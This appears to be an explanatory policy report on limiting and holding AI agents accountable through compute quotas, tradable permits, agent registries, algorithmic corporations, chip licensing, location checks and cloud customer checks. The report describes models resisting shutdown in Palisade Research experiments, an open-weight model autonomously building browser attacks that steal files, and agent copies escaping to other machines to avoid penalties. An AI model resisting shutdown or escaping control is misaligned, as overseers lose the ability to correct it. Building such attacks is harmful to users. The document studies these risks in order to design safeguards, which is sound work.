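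Google now distributes several hundred thousand chips through an internal market. Administrators give each team credits, and software sets a price for each type of chip about once a minute so that demand matches supply. A team with urgent work can pay a high price while others wait for a lower one. Sivan and colleagues proved, for a simplified case with one type of chip, that this market wastes nothing and is approximately fair even when some jobs are worth much more than others. Systems that entitle each team to a number of chip-hours lose those properties, because they treat every job as equally valuable.

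Sivan and colleagues also like that administrators can issue extra credits to one team without taking any from another. But extra credits don't add chips, so they push up prices and every other team can buy slightly less. The market also relies on managers with the authority to decide how much each team deserves, and no one has that authority over a whole industry.

An auction avoids such judgements by selling capacity to the highest bidders, but they may be the worst people to have it. An operator whose agents can each steal 1,000 dollars can outbid one whose agents each earn 50 dollars in honest fees, so the regulator would still have to screen the bidders.

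Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable permits, mainly to save energy and help smaller companies. As in carbon markets, companies would receive allowances, trade them, and pay a heavy penalty for exceeding what they hold. The regulator could auction the first allowances or give them away. Under "grandfathering", each company receives

allowance = γ × past use

where γ is a number below one. Under "benchmarking", the allowance depends on a company's output and on how much computation an efficient company would need to produce it. If the benchmark is 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, a company that produces a billion answers gets 10²⁴ FLOP. This rewards efficiency, but an operator that doubles its output by running twice as many agents also doubles its allowance. Benchmarking therefore cannot cap the number of agents.

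Trading suits compute less well than carbon, because the harm from a chip depends heavily on who is using it, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. If a regulator cuts an operator's quota as a punishment and the operator can buy the capacity back the next day, the punishment amounts to a fine. The regulator would have to bar operators under sanction from buying permits. For accountability, the best arrangement is probably a small equal share for everyone, plus extra capacity that the regulator can withhold.

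### A free allowance, with deposits for more

A proposal called httpi applies much the same idea to requests. It would add a check on the client's identity to https, the protocol that lets a browser confirm which website it has reached. Every person would get a free allowance of requests across all participating services. Businesses would get none, but anyone could raise their limit by putting down a deposit.

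Both sides would keep logs for a few days, and an automated court could use signed logs to lower an offender's limit or take the deposit. Several AI systems would bet on what a human judge would decide. Human judges would decide some cases themselves, and serious cases more often. Penalties would also apply to the people behind a business and any other businesses they own, so they could not avoid the penalties by starting a new company.

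Suppose the free limit is 1,000 requests a day and each additional 100 requires a deposit of 10 dollars. An operator who wants 100,000 requests a day must deposit 9,900 dollars, which is nearly everything the operator with 10,000 dollars owns. The deposit is the same whether one agent sends the requests or a thousand do.

The free allowance gives people a reason to trade in identities. By borrowing the identities of 99 other people, the operator could send just as many requests without a deposit. An honest operator would gain little from this, because it would get its deposit back anyway, but a dishonest one would avoid losing 9,900 dollars. The proposal counters this with a low free limit and a reward for anyone who proves they hold someone else's key, which would make selling a key risky.

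So far httpi is only an outline, and it depends on most services joining, because an agent with a limit of zero could still use any service that had not joined. Proponents of httpi expect attackers to concentrate on the remaining services until those services join too. This is plausible, but it means the scheme would be weakest at the start.

Bornstein and Bedi suggest a deposit for developers as well. A company would pay before building a model and get the money back with interest after a set period if the model had caused no safety problems.

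### How a fixed quota loosens

When chips get cheaper, an operator can fill a quota set in FLOP for less money, but the quota doesn't allow any more computation. A quota set in chips or dollars would loosen with each new generation of hardware. More efficient software loosens all of these quotas, because the same amount of computation can train a more capable model or run more agents.

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a difficult science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall fastest when a capability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years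 later.

Roodman and Bye describe this decline as six times faster than the decline in compute prices, so cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of it. Software does not explain all the rest, because prices also fall when companies accept smaller profits. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a decline of five- to tenfold a year and attributes it to competition, hardware and algorithms. The 13-fold figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast a quota in dollars would loosen, but it probably overstates how fast a quota in FLOP would.

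Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To hold capability constant, regulators would then have to lower the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip during the third year. If the cap stayed the same, within six years a legal training run could match the capability of one of today's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP runs. That is a long extrapolation, but the possibility of such progress is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better algorithms. In an emergency, their draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately, for up to 30 days, before the member governments on its council have to approve the change.

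Even under a fixed quota in FLOP per second, newer hardware can let an operator run more agents, because running them also depends on memory and on the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents an index that takes these into account. Using this index, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. An operator with a fixed quota of raw computing power and an average mix of chips could therefore run almost 1.8 times as many agents after a year, before any improvement in software. A quota on the capacity to run agents should use a measure like Li's.

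Regulators can cut quotas regularly, as carbon regulators do, by multiplying them each year by a factor γ. But if software cuts the compute each agent needs threefold a year, γ has to be one-third to keep the number of agents steady. Companies would resist losing two-thirds of their allowance every year, especially while the world's supply was growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, a company whose fixed quota equals 10 per cent of the total has less than 4 per cent a year later. More efficient software would let the company run more agents than before, but it could still fall behind its competitors.

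### Large firms and small-scale harm

Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute, and some allocation rules would make it worse. Grandfathering gives the most to whoever already uses the most. Applied to countries, it would preserve the existing distribution. Since 2022, 72 per cent of global compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Even a uniform cap can protect incumbents. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Under their draft, the owners could keep those models but newcomers could not train new ones on the same scale, although newcomers could use the many that are open-weight.

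Bornstein and Bedi argue that a few companies already dominate AI without any quota, and that permits would help smaller rivals because an efficient company could sell the permits it did not need. Their argument is persuasive if the regulator uses benchmarking. Under grandfathering, a start-up with no past use receives no permits and has to buy them from the companies it wants to compete with. An exemption for small users would help start-ups more, and Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from the controls.

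But an exemption for small users also covers those who do harm. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in an isolated test environment, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about 1,000 dollars each. The attacks could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. No plausible quota on running capacity would be low enough to prevent one such attack.

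Sastry and colleagues accept that small-scale uses need other remedies, and would reserve compute controls for risks that justify acting in advance. A quota could still limit the number of attacks, since a thousand attacks at 1,000 dollars each would take about a million dollars' worth of computing. A strict enough cap on training might also have kept the developer from building the model, but it cannot affect weights that people have already downloaded. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, the same attack will cost about 77 dollars a year later.

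## What a revocable registration would attach to

An attack that costs a thousand dollars would fit within any plausible compute quota, but the attacker may still need a bank account, a rented server or a paying customer. If banks, server hosts and customers deal only with registered agents, withdrawing the registration hurts the attacker even if the attack uses little compute. Lawmakers would first have to decide whether to register developers, models, running instances, principals or a new kind of legal entity, because that choice determines who suffers when an official cancels a registration.

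### Registering models and agents

Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) proposes two registers, the first for the most advanced models. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and data it used, what safety tests it ran and what risks it knows of, but would not have to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that the model's registration was valid, perhaps every time they used it, and would face penalties if they did not. Employers already have a similar duty to check that recruits may legally work in the country. If a dangerous capability came to light, the government could suspend the registration and buyers would have to stop using the model.

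Suspending a model's registration makes sense when the fault lies in the model. It is a poor way to discipline an operator, because if one customer in 10,000 uses the model for fraud, suspension also stops the other 9,999. Cancelling the developer's registration would be worse, since it would stop everything the company sells.

Hadfield's second register is for agents and is modelled on the company register, where someone who wants to sue a company can look up its address for legal papers without having to find the shareholders. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two ways to do something similar for AI. One is to register every agent to a person or organisation that is accountable for whatever the agent does. Existing law complicates this, because courts seldom hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal usually answers only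 for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. If the instruction was just to make a million dollars, it is hard to say where that authority ends. The other way is to make the agent a legal person that can itself be sued, in which case it must have assets that a court can seize.

As in Chan and colleagues' identity binding, the register need not make the person's name public. In the design in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a registrar holds the identity, and others can verify that an identified legal person is behind an agent without learning who that person is. Software also checks each regulated action against the agent's terms before the action goes ahead.

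### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use "thin" identity to mean a link between an AI system's act and a human, much like the link that know-your-customer checks create between a bank transfer and a person. To show why it is needed, they imagine a man in 2030 who asks his AI assistant to speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and bring in some small open-weight ones. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, and nobody claims the copy that approved the connection. A register of instances would have given the investigators a list of programs that had already shut down.

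Arbel and colleagues consider thin identity necessary but not sufficient. If a shop assistant murders someone, the law punishes the assistant, whether or not it also punishes the shop, because the shop often had no way of knowing it would happen. An AI agent's owner may likewise be careful and still not know what the agent will do, so punishing the owner would prevent little harm. They therefore want to penalize the agent itself. This requires "thick" identity, which means finding the set of AI processes that pursue the same goals, so that a penalty sets back the goals behind the harm. Their argument requires only that agents change course when an action would bring a penalty, not that they be conscious.

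Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two people. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences, or give Betty her money before a court can seize it. The law then has to punish both twins to deter them. Even someone who could tell the twins apart perfectly would not know which rule to apply, because that depends on what the twins want.

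Copies of a model raise the same difficulty. Two copies with identical weights may cooperate or compete if one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. In experiments by Palisade Research, some models resisted shutdown more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak, because the warning about never running again could have produced the effect on its own.

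### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues would create a legal entity that gives AI copies a reason to act as one, rather than try to discover which copies share a goal. People own this "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI systems run it. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its owners must disclose who they are, which many American states do not require of the owners of a limited liability company, and a change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record.

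An A-corp's owners have limited liability, so a creditor can take what the A-corp owns but generally not the owners' other property. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented deters nobody, and that limited liability encourages people to use A-corps instead of sending out anonymous agents. They would accept reducing this protection if experience showed that a reduction was needed.

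When someone sets up an A-corp, an AI manager receives a master key, which is a secret code for signing the A-corp's decisions. A public registry holds a matching key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Whoever has the master key can spend the A-corp's money, commit it to contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue and withdraw tokens that carry narrower powers. In the home internet story, one copy might receive a token to inspect the network settings without changing them, and another a token to spend up to 100 dollars. A bank or shop checks that the token covers the transaction and does not need to know which copy is presenting it. If something goes wrong, investigators can follow the signatures back to the master key and the owner.

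Withdrawal can therefore happen at two levels. The manager can cancel one copy's token, and the authorities can seize the A-corp's assets or dissolve it. Anything signed with a valid credential counts as the A-corp's own act, so the manager cannot escape a penalty by blaming a subordinate copy.

### Assets in place of a head count

The A-corp's assets work as a bond. An agent needs resources to pursue any goal, and above all it needs compute to run. An A-corp that has to pay damages can buy less compute and fewer other resources. In the deterrence inequality, L is what the A-corp owns.

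This is why Arbel and colleagues think nobody needs to count the copies inside one A-corp. All of them depend on the same account, and if any of them does harm, a court can take the damages from that account without identifying the copy responsible. A fine for harm Anna did would therefore hurt Betty too, even if Betty cared nothing for Anna. The manager has good reason to give wide powers only to copies that share its goals and to watch the others closely. If it chooses badly, the copies will spend the money on competing projects and the A-corp will fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals.

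Making more copies is also costly under this scheme, because the manager can no longer use any money it gives a new copy. A copy that escapes to another computer has no assets or credential, and a compute provider would rather sell to a customer it can sue. This works only if the escaped copy has to buy compute, so it does nothing about a copy that someone runs on their own machine.

A more basic weakness of the scheme is that an A-corp's assets do not grow when its manager starts more copies. An A-corp with $10,000 could still profit from the thousand-instance fraud described earlier. A court would not need to count the copies, but whoever set the A-corp's minimum capital would need to know how much business the copies did. Market selection won't correct this either, because it eliminates A-corps that lose money, and a fraud that nobody proves makes money.

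The manager must also care about what happens after the penalty. If its only task ends before a court empties the account, it loses nothing it needs. The owner would still lose the money, unless the owner had already withdrawn it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a different problem, that an owner might pay out all the assets as dividends and wind up the A-corp. Creditors can sometimes reverse such payments in court, but by then they are pursuing the owner again. It would be safer to require part of the capital to stay in escrow for some time after the A-corp closes.

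### Empty shells and serial owners

An owner could also form many A-corps and put almost nothing in each. Suppose an owner with 10,000 dollars sets up a hundred A-corps with 100 dollars each, and one of them does 50,000 dollars of harm. The victim can collect only 100 dollars, and the other ninety-nine keep operating. If the owner had used a single A-corp, the victim could have collected all 10,000 dollars.

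Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each A-corp costs money and that splitting up a business makes it harder to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has a valuable name to protect, unlike a small fraudulent operator. The cost of funding A-corps discourages such an operator from forming many of them only if the law sets a minimum, and Arbel and colleagues do not propose an amount. With a minimum of 5,000 dollars, the operator in the example could form only two.

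Their other safeguard is veil piercing, in which a court makes owners pay personally because they underfunded a company, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. This helps when the owner is rich, but if the owner is judgment-proof, the court can again collect 10,000 dollars at most. Courts can also be reluctant to pierce the veil. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite, a man had divided his taxi business among ten companies with two cabs each. New York's highest court ruled that the companies' carrying only the minimum insurance was not enough to make him pay personally.

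Disclosed ownership offers a better remedy. If the registry shows that one person owns a hundred A-corps, the law could treat the A-corps' assets as a single fund and let a regulator suspend them all at once. The owner would then try to avoid this by paying a hundred other people to register as owners. Thick identity was meant to make up for the limits of thin identity, but the A-corp still depends on thin identity, because it works only if the registry records the real owners.

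Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is planning an entity that closely resembles the A-corp. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage day to day. Its single owner would have to keep it adequately capitalised, and would lose limited liability for failing to do so or for using the company for fraud. The company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it dealt with that it was part of a test. Officials could suspend the company, revoke its authorisation or ask a court to dissolve it.

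A committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice would decide which companies to admit to the 30-month trial. That should stop anyone from forming a hundred empty companies, but such a committee could not screen millions of agents. The published outline doesn't say how much capital is adequate. The Next Web noted in *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* that the official who would run the programme wrote the plan with the founder of the firm building it. Jenkins (2026) objects to protecting the owners of such systems from liability at all, and reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the entity would protect them as intended. Jenkins expects the bill to reach the legislature in 2027.

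### Registration as a condition of doing business

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) addresses the problem of capital by proposing three levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard level adds legal protections, including limited liability, to encourage voluntary registration. At the full level, the agent's backers must post a surety bond through a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) and accept a set procedure for disputes. Werbach expects the register's information to make an insurance market possible, and the system to sustain itself without government mandates.

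Voluntary registration will probably attract the operators who need it least. Customers can insist on hiring a fully registered agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no such choice. Arbel and colleagues add that agents can lie about their credentials, that some customers want anonymity because they are breaking the law themselves, and that others would rather not ask. They conclude that the law should eventually require agents to register and businesses to check. Hadfield reaches a similar conclusion about private registers, which can bind only their own members.

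Even compulsory registration achieves little if an operator can register again the next day. People can't easily change their faces or families, an obstacle that *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls "identity friction". Software lacks this friction, so a registry has to create it. The paper compares a sanctioned agent that clones itself to a "phoenix company", which leaves its debts behind and reopens under a new name.

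Leibo and colleagues outline two kinds of registry. In an "individualist" registry, each agent has a permanent identity, possibly backed by a stake. An agent that breaks the rules loses its registration and any stake. Other agents then have to refuse it service or risk sanctions themselves, and companies that supply models check the list of offenders before giving anyone access. A sanctioned operator might be unable to register new agents, or might get only probationary registrations for them. In a "relational" registry, a new agent needs a supervisor that agrees to monitor it and shares in the penalty if it does harm, so a copy of a sanctioned agent would struggle to find one.

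Probation for copies resembles the "dues" imposed on every newcomer in Friedman and Resnick's model. But if a registrar can trace a new agent to an operator under sanction, it can limit them to that agent. It might cap the agent's transactions at $100 for six months while letting other newcomers trade freely. If the operator registers under a stranger's name, the registrar must either miss the cheat or put every newcomer on probation. Leibo and colleagues therefore want identities that nobody can transfer, and they worry that poor people might sell theirs to AI systems.

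Lawmakers would also have to decide how long a bad record should last. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke one contract by accident should be blacklisted forever, and they cite research in which erasing some records leaves people better off. They also raise the possibility of letting agents trade their records. That seems likely to weaken deterrence, because an operator with a bad record could buy a good one.

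### Gatekeepers as police

The A-corp needs an owner whom the registry can name. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen and Pearson (2026) consider agents that have none, perhaps because the owner has died or is an empty shell company. They ask whether requiring such agents to hold capital would make them behave better, though they call the essay an exploratory test, not a recommendation. For the requirement to work, an agent would need a lasting identity, a reason to value money, and assets within reach of a court. They think most agents would value money because they need compute. A fine would leave even an agent that wanted only to read Proust with less money to buy the compute it needs for reading.

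Cowen and Pearson are less confident about identity. Some combination of weights, code and context makes a decision, and it may not be what later loses the money. They call this the incidence problem, and they think the A-corp makes it more obvious without solving it. Requiring capital at registration also creates a paradox. Unless someone lends it the money, an agent has to earn its capital outside the system before it can join, which shows that it can survive outside.

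Since nobody can order such an agent to register, Cowen and Pearson would put pressure on those it deals with. Compute providers could demand credentials, and anyone who did business with an unregistered agent might become liable for its actions. They cite Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, who likens an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, which the law presumes unlawful and any compliant provider may turn away. They concede that agents could use private hardware, stolen credentials or human front men, and that the scheme would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding.

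In a reply, Broughel points out that under this proposal the capital requirement never applies to the agent directly. Instead, the companies that sell compute and move money would enforce it. This kind of enforcement has a poor reputation in the United States because of Operation Choke Point, in which the Justice Department, starting in 2013, pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. Broughel blames the choice of targets and the lack of a statute, and defends the method itself. If an agent has no owner to fine and no office to search, its suppliers may be the only parties the law can act against. Private companies already do this kind of enforcement for email, where the few that handle most inboxes filter out spam.

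Broughel also suggests that payment processors and compute providers collect a small fee on each transaction an agent makes. At one cent each, ten million spam messages would cost $100,000. The fee would not deter fraud involving large sums per transaction, since an agent could move $50,000 in stolen money for the same cent.

The harder problem is that gatekeepers might turn away honest customers. Cowen and Pearson expect any law that treats agents and people differently to be difficult to enforce, because agents can hire people or pose as them. Suppose a cloud provider expects to earn $50 from a new customer who claims to be human. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the customer is an unregistered agent that will do $100,000 of damage, the provider's expected liability is $100, so it should turn the customer away. Arbel and colleagues suggest making businesses jointly liable when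 they fail to verify a credential. If the law also protected providers that made the required check, the provider could afford to accept the customer.

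## Chips and cloud services as means of enforcing a quota

A cloud provider that checks its customers' credentials can also record how much compute they use and cut them off when they reach a limit. An operator that owns its chips has no provider to cut it off, so engineers have proposed building limits into the chips themselves. Nvidia has begun to offer software that reports where its chips are.

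### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has an unused licence from a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. It works like this:

1. Each chip has an identity number that is very hard to change. Its firmware contains the regulator's public key, which can verify the regulator's signature but cannot produce one.
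2. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for a licence. If the regulator agrees, it signs a small file containing that number, a number for the licence itself, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
3. The chip checks the signature and both numbers. If it has not used the licence before, it records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot alter and adds the allowance to a meter.
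4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and without one it does no more work.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder variant in which the chip slows down instead of stopping. The system is "offline" because the chip needs no connection to the regulator. An owner whose machines are cut off from the internet could apply by email.

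Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.75 billion cycles a second would use up in about six and a half days. If the regulator stopped issuing licences to an owner, each chip would run for a week at most, unless the owner had saved licences. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie suggests issuing new licences only after the owner's chips send signed reports confirming that they have used their old licences.

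Shorter licences would let the regulator act faster, but chips may have little secure memory for recording them. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits that it can set once and never reset. If each licence used one bit and a chip's 100 bits had to last five years, each licence would have to run for about 18 days.

Clock cycles measure time, not useful work. An H100 performs about 565,000 operations per cycle at peak speed, so the sample licence allows at most 5.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and less in practice.

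Offline licensing still exists only as a design. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and Nvidia's documentation suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. Issuing the licences would probably cost more than the engineering. A million chips with weekly licences would need 52 million licences a year, so officials would have to automate nearly all approvals. Petrie thinks manufacturers might cooperate if licensing let them sell chips to customers that export controls now exclude, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says a regulation or treaty would probably have to compel them.

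Chips already sold are a weakness, because their owners can refuse the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty, or of easy approval to buy more chips. The unlicensed chips' share of total computing power would also shrink. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips in use today will provide at most 38 per cent of it in a year and 15 per cent in two years. But they could still provide plenty of computing power for an operator whose agents cheat customers.

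Firmware also cannot stop physical tampering with the chip. Petrie expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Licensing would therefore be better at stopping a large training run than at disciplining an operator with a dozen chips.

### Checking where a chip is

A regulator that limits an owner's chips has to know where they are, and a delay-based location check can help. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip.

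Suppose a company says that its chips are in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres from the Chinese city of Shenzhen. A message sent by fibre from a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return. If a chip's reply arrives five milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in Shenzhen. But if the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a slow connection.

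Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner could delay replies to hide a chip's location, or use faster private lines to make the chip seem closer to a landmark server. A regulator could guard against fast lines by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no line can exceed. This allows 150 kilometres of distance per millisecond of round trip, but the regulator would then need more landmark servers to locate chips as precisely. The check also does not work while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship.

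Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, but they give no figures for its accuracy. They rate the method's effectiveness as high, based on their own judgement rather than test results.

One estimate puts the cost at less than $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a much lower figure from the same earlier study, under $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance. Even $12.5 million is about the price of 400 H100s, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

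In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that customers install to monitor their chips' power use, errors and workload. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in, using network delays and the chip's security features instead of GPS.

By 30 November 2026 the tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia announced that day that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no starting date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

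Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the reseller International Computer Concepts, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. He was less happy about new export rules under which honest customers in Malaysia are checked again after passing screening.

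Fleet Intelligence can show that a chip has moved, but it cannot shut the chip down or slow it. A smuggler would not install the software, so investigators would have to treat a missing report as suspicious, and to know which reports were missing they would need a list of who should have which chips. Nvidia can punish a company by refusing to sell it more chips, which is a serious threat to a company that wants to grow but not to one that already has all the chips it needs.

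Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a check that needs no software on the chip. An inspector would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If an owner has secretly moved 10 per cent of its chips, a request for 20 chips has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one that is missing.

Avellar and Grunewald expect such requests to add little to the replacements that data centres already make, which one study put at about nine a year for every 2,000 chips. In a fleet of that size, 20 returns would more than triple the number of chips that staff remove in a year, but would affect only 1 per cent of the fleet, and the owner would get the chips back.

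### Limiting the links between chips

Developers train large models on many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. A networking limit slows that exchange. Suppose groups of chips compute for 10 seconds in each training step and then exchange 200 gigabytes, roughly the amount for a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter. Over links that carry 100 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes two seconds, and the chips spend 83 per cent of the time computing. At one gigabyte a second, the exchange takes 200 seconds, and the chips spend less than 5 per cent of the time computing.

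Running a finished model requires much less traffic between groups of chips than training does, if the model fits within one group. A networking limit therefore restricts training but does little to stop someone from running many copies of a finished model.

Nvidia has shipped a simple version of this in the A800 and H800, chips it designed for China with slower links than the standard models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests exporting network-limited chips to countries that would not be allowed to buy normal ones. A stricter design, in which a chip connects at full speed only to an approved group of other chips, is still a proposal. For honest buyers, the main drawback of either design is slower training. Training methods that exchange data less often also weaken the limit. If the chips in the example exchanged data only once every 100 steps,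 the average wait would fall back to two seconds per step.

### Rules that can change after the chip is sold

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a small security processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would check the chip's work against rules and block anything that broke them. Because the rules would be software, regulators could change them after the chips are sold, for instance to lower a training cap as algorithms improve.

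A simple meter on one chip cannot show whether that chip is working alone or as part of a thousand-chip training run. In principle, FlexHEG could address this by having security processors exchange signed records, add up the compute used across the whole run, and halt it at the cap.

FlexHEG remains a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes software location checks as feasible in the near term but says hardware versions with strong tamper resistance still need research and development. Petrie estimates that a hardware version of offline licensing, which is simpler than FlexHEG, would take two to four years, so a full FlexHEG system would probably take at least that long. It would also require new hardware, so it could not cover chips already in use.

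### Counting use in the cloud

Chip licences are a clumsy way to discipline an operator that rents its compute, because the regulator would have to withhold them from the cloud provider, and every other customer on those chips would lose service too. The provider can instead suspend only that operator's account.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed giving cloud providers duties like those of banks and airlines, which already check identities, keep records and turn some customers away. They argued that the billing records and basic data on hardware use that providers have are probably enough to estimate how much compute a job has used and to tell training from running a model. But providers cannot check what data a customer trained on without access to the customer's code and data.

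At the time, an executive order from President Biden called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A later US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, certain other countries or Macau.

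Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule combines the totals of data centres that share work over a network, so a provider cannot avoid it by dividing the chips between two linked buildings. Providers that were already over the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

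This is a quota on capacity, but it depends on where a customer is headquartered, not on how the customer behaves. It also requires identity checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to investigate their customers and anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a thorough know-your-customer check for chip buyers, and a cloud provider could run much the same check. The seller records the customer's registration number, address, owners, directors and intended use, then compares the names with lists of restricted companies. Software can do most of the searching, but it misses owners who are not in its data.

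The same records could be used to check any operator's quota. Suppose an operator is allowed 3 × 10²³ FLOP every six months and has three accounts with one provider. The provider applies the formula for training compute to each account, assuming the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Account | H100s | Days | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company | 200 | 20 | 1.37 × 10²³ |
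| Subsidiary | 300 | 15 | 1.54 × 10²³ |
| Company in a relative's name | 100 | 25 | 0.85 × 10²³ |
| Total | | | 3.76 × 10²³ |

In this case, knowing who controls the accounts matters far more than measuring their use precisely. Each account is well within the quota, and so are the first two together, at 2.91 × 10²³. The provider will find the operator over the quota only if it discovers that the operator also controls the third company. If it does, errors in the third account's meter hardly matter, because the total exceeds the quota even if that company's chips ran at only 5 per cent of their peak speed.

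The provider could then suspend all three accounts until the next period. It would do better to keep a running total and refuse new jobs as the operator approached the limit. The twice-yearly reports that Avellar and Grunewald propose might not reveal an overrun until months after it happened.

If the subsidiary rented its chips from a second provider, the first would count 2.22 × 10²³ FLOP and the second 1.54 × 10²³, and neither would see a breach. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Heim and colleagues want AI companies that run their own data centres to count their internal use as if they were their own customers, although these companies would have a reason to undercount.

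### Privacy and security

Usage records can reveal trade secrets even if they contain no code or data. A competitor who saw a sudden jump in a company's power use might infer that it had started training a new model. In the example with two providers, each could send the customer's identity and total usage to a neutral body, which would tell them only whether the customer had exceeded its quota. A location check could report that a chip was in an approved country without giving its address. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a FlexHEG design for location checks with privacy protections.

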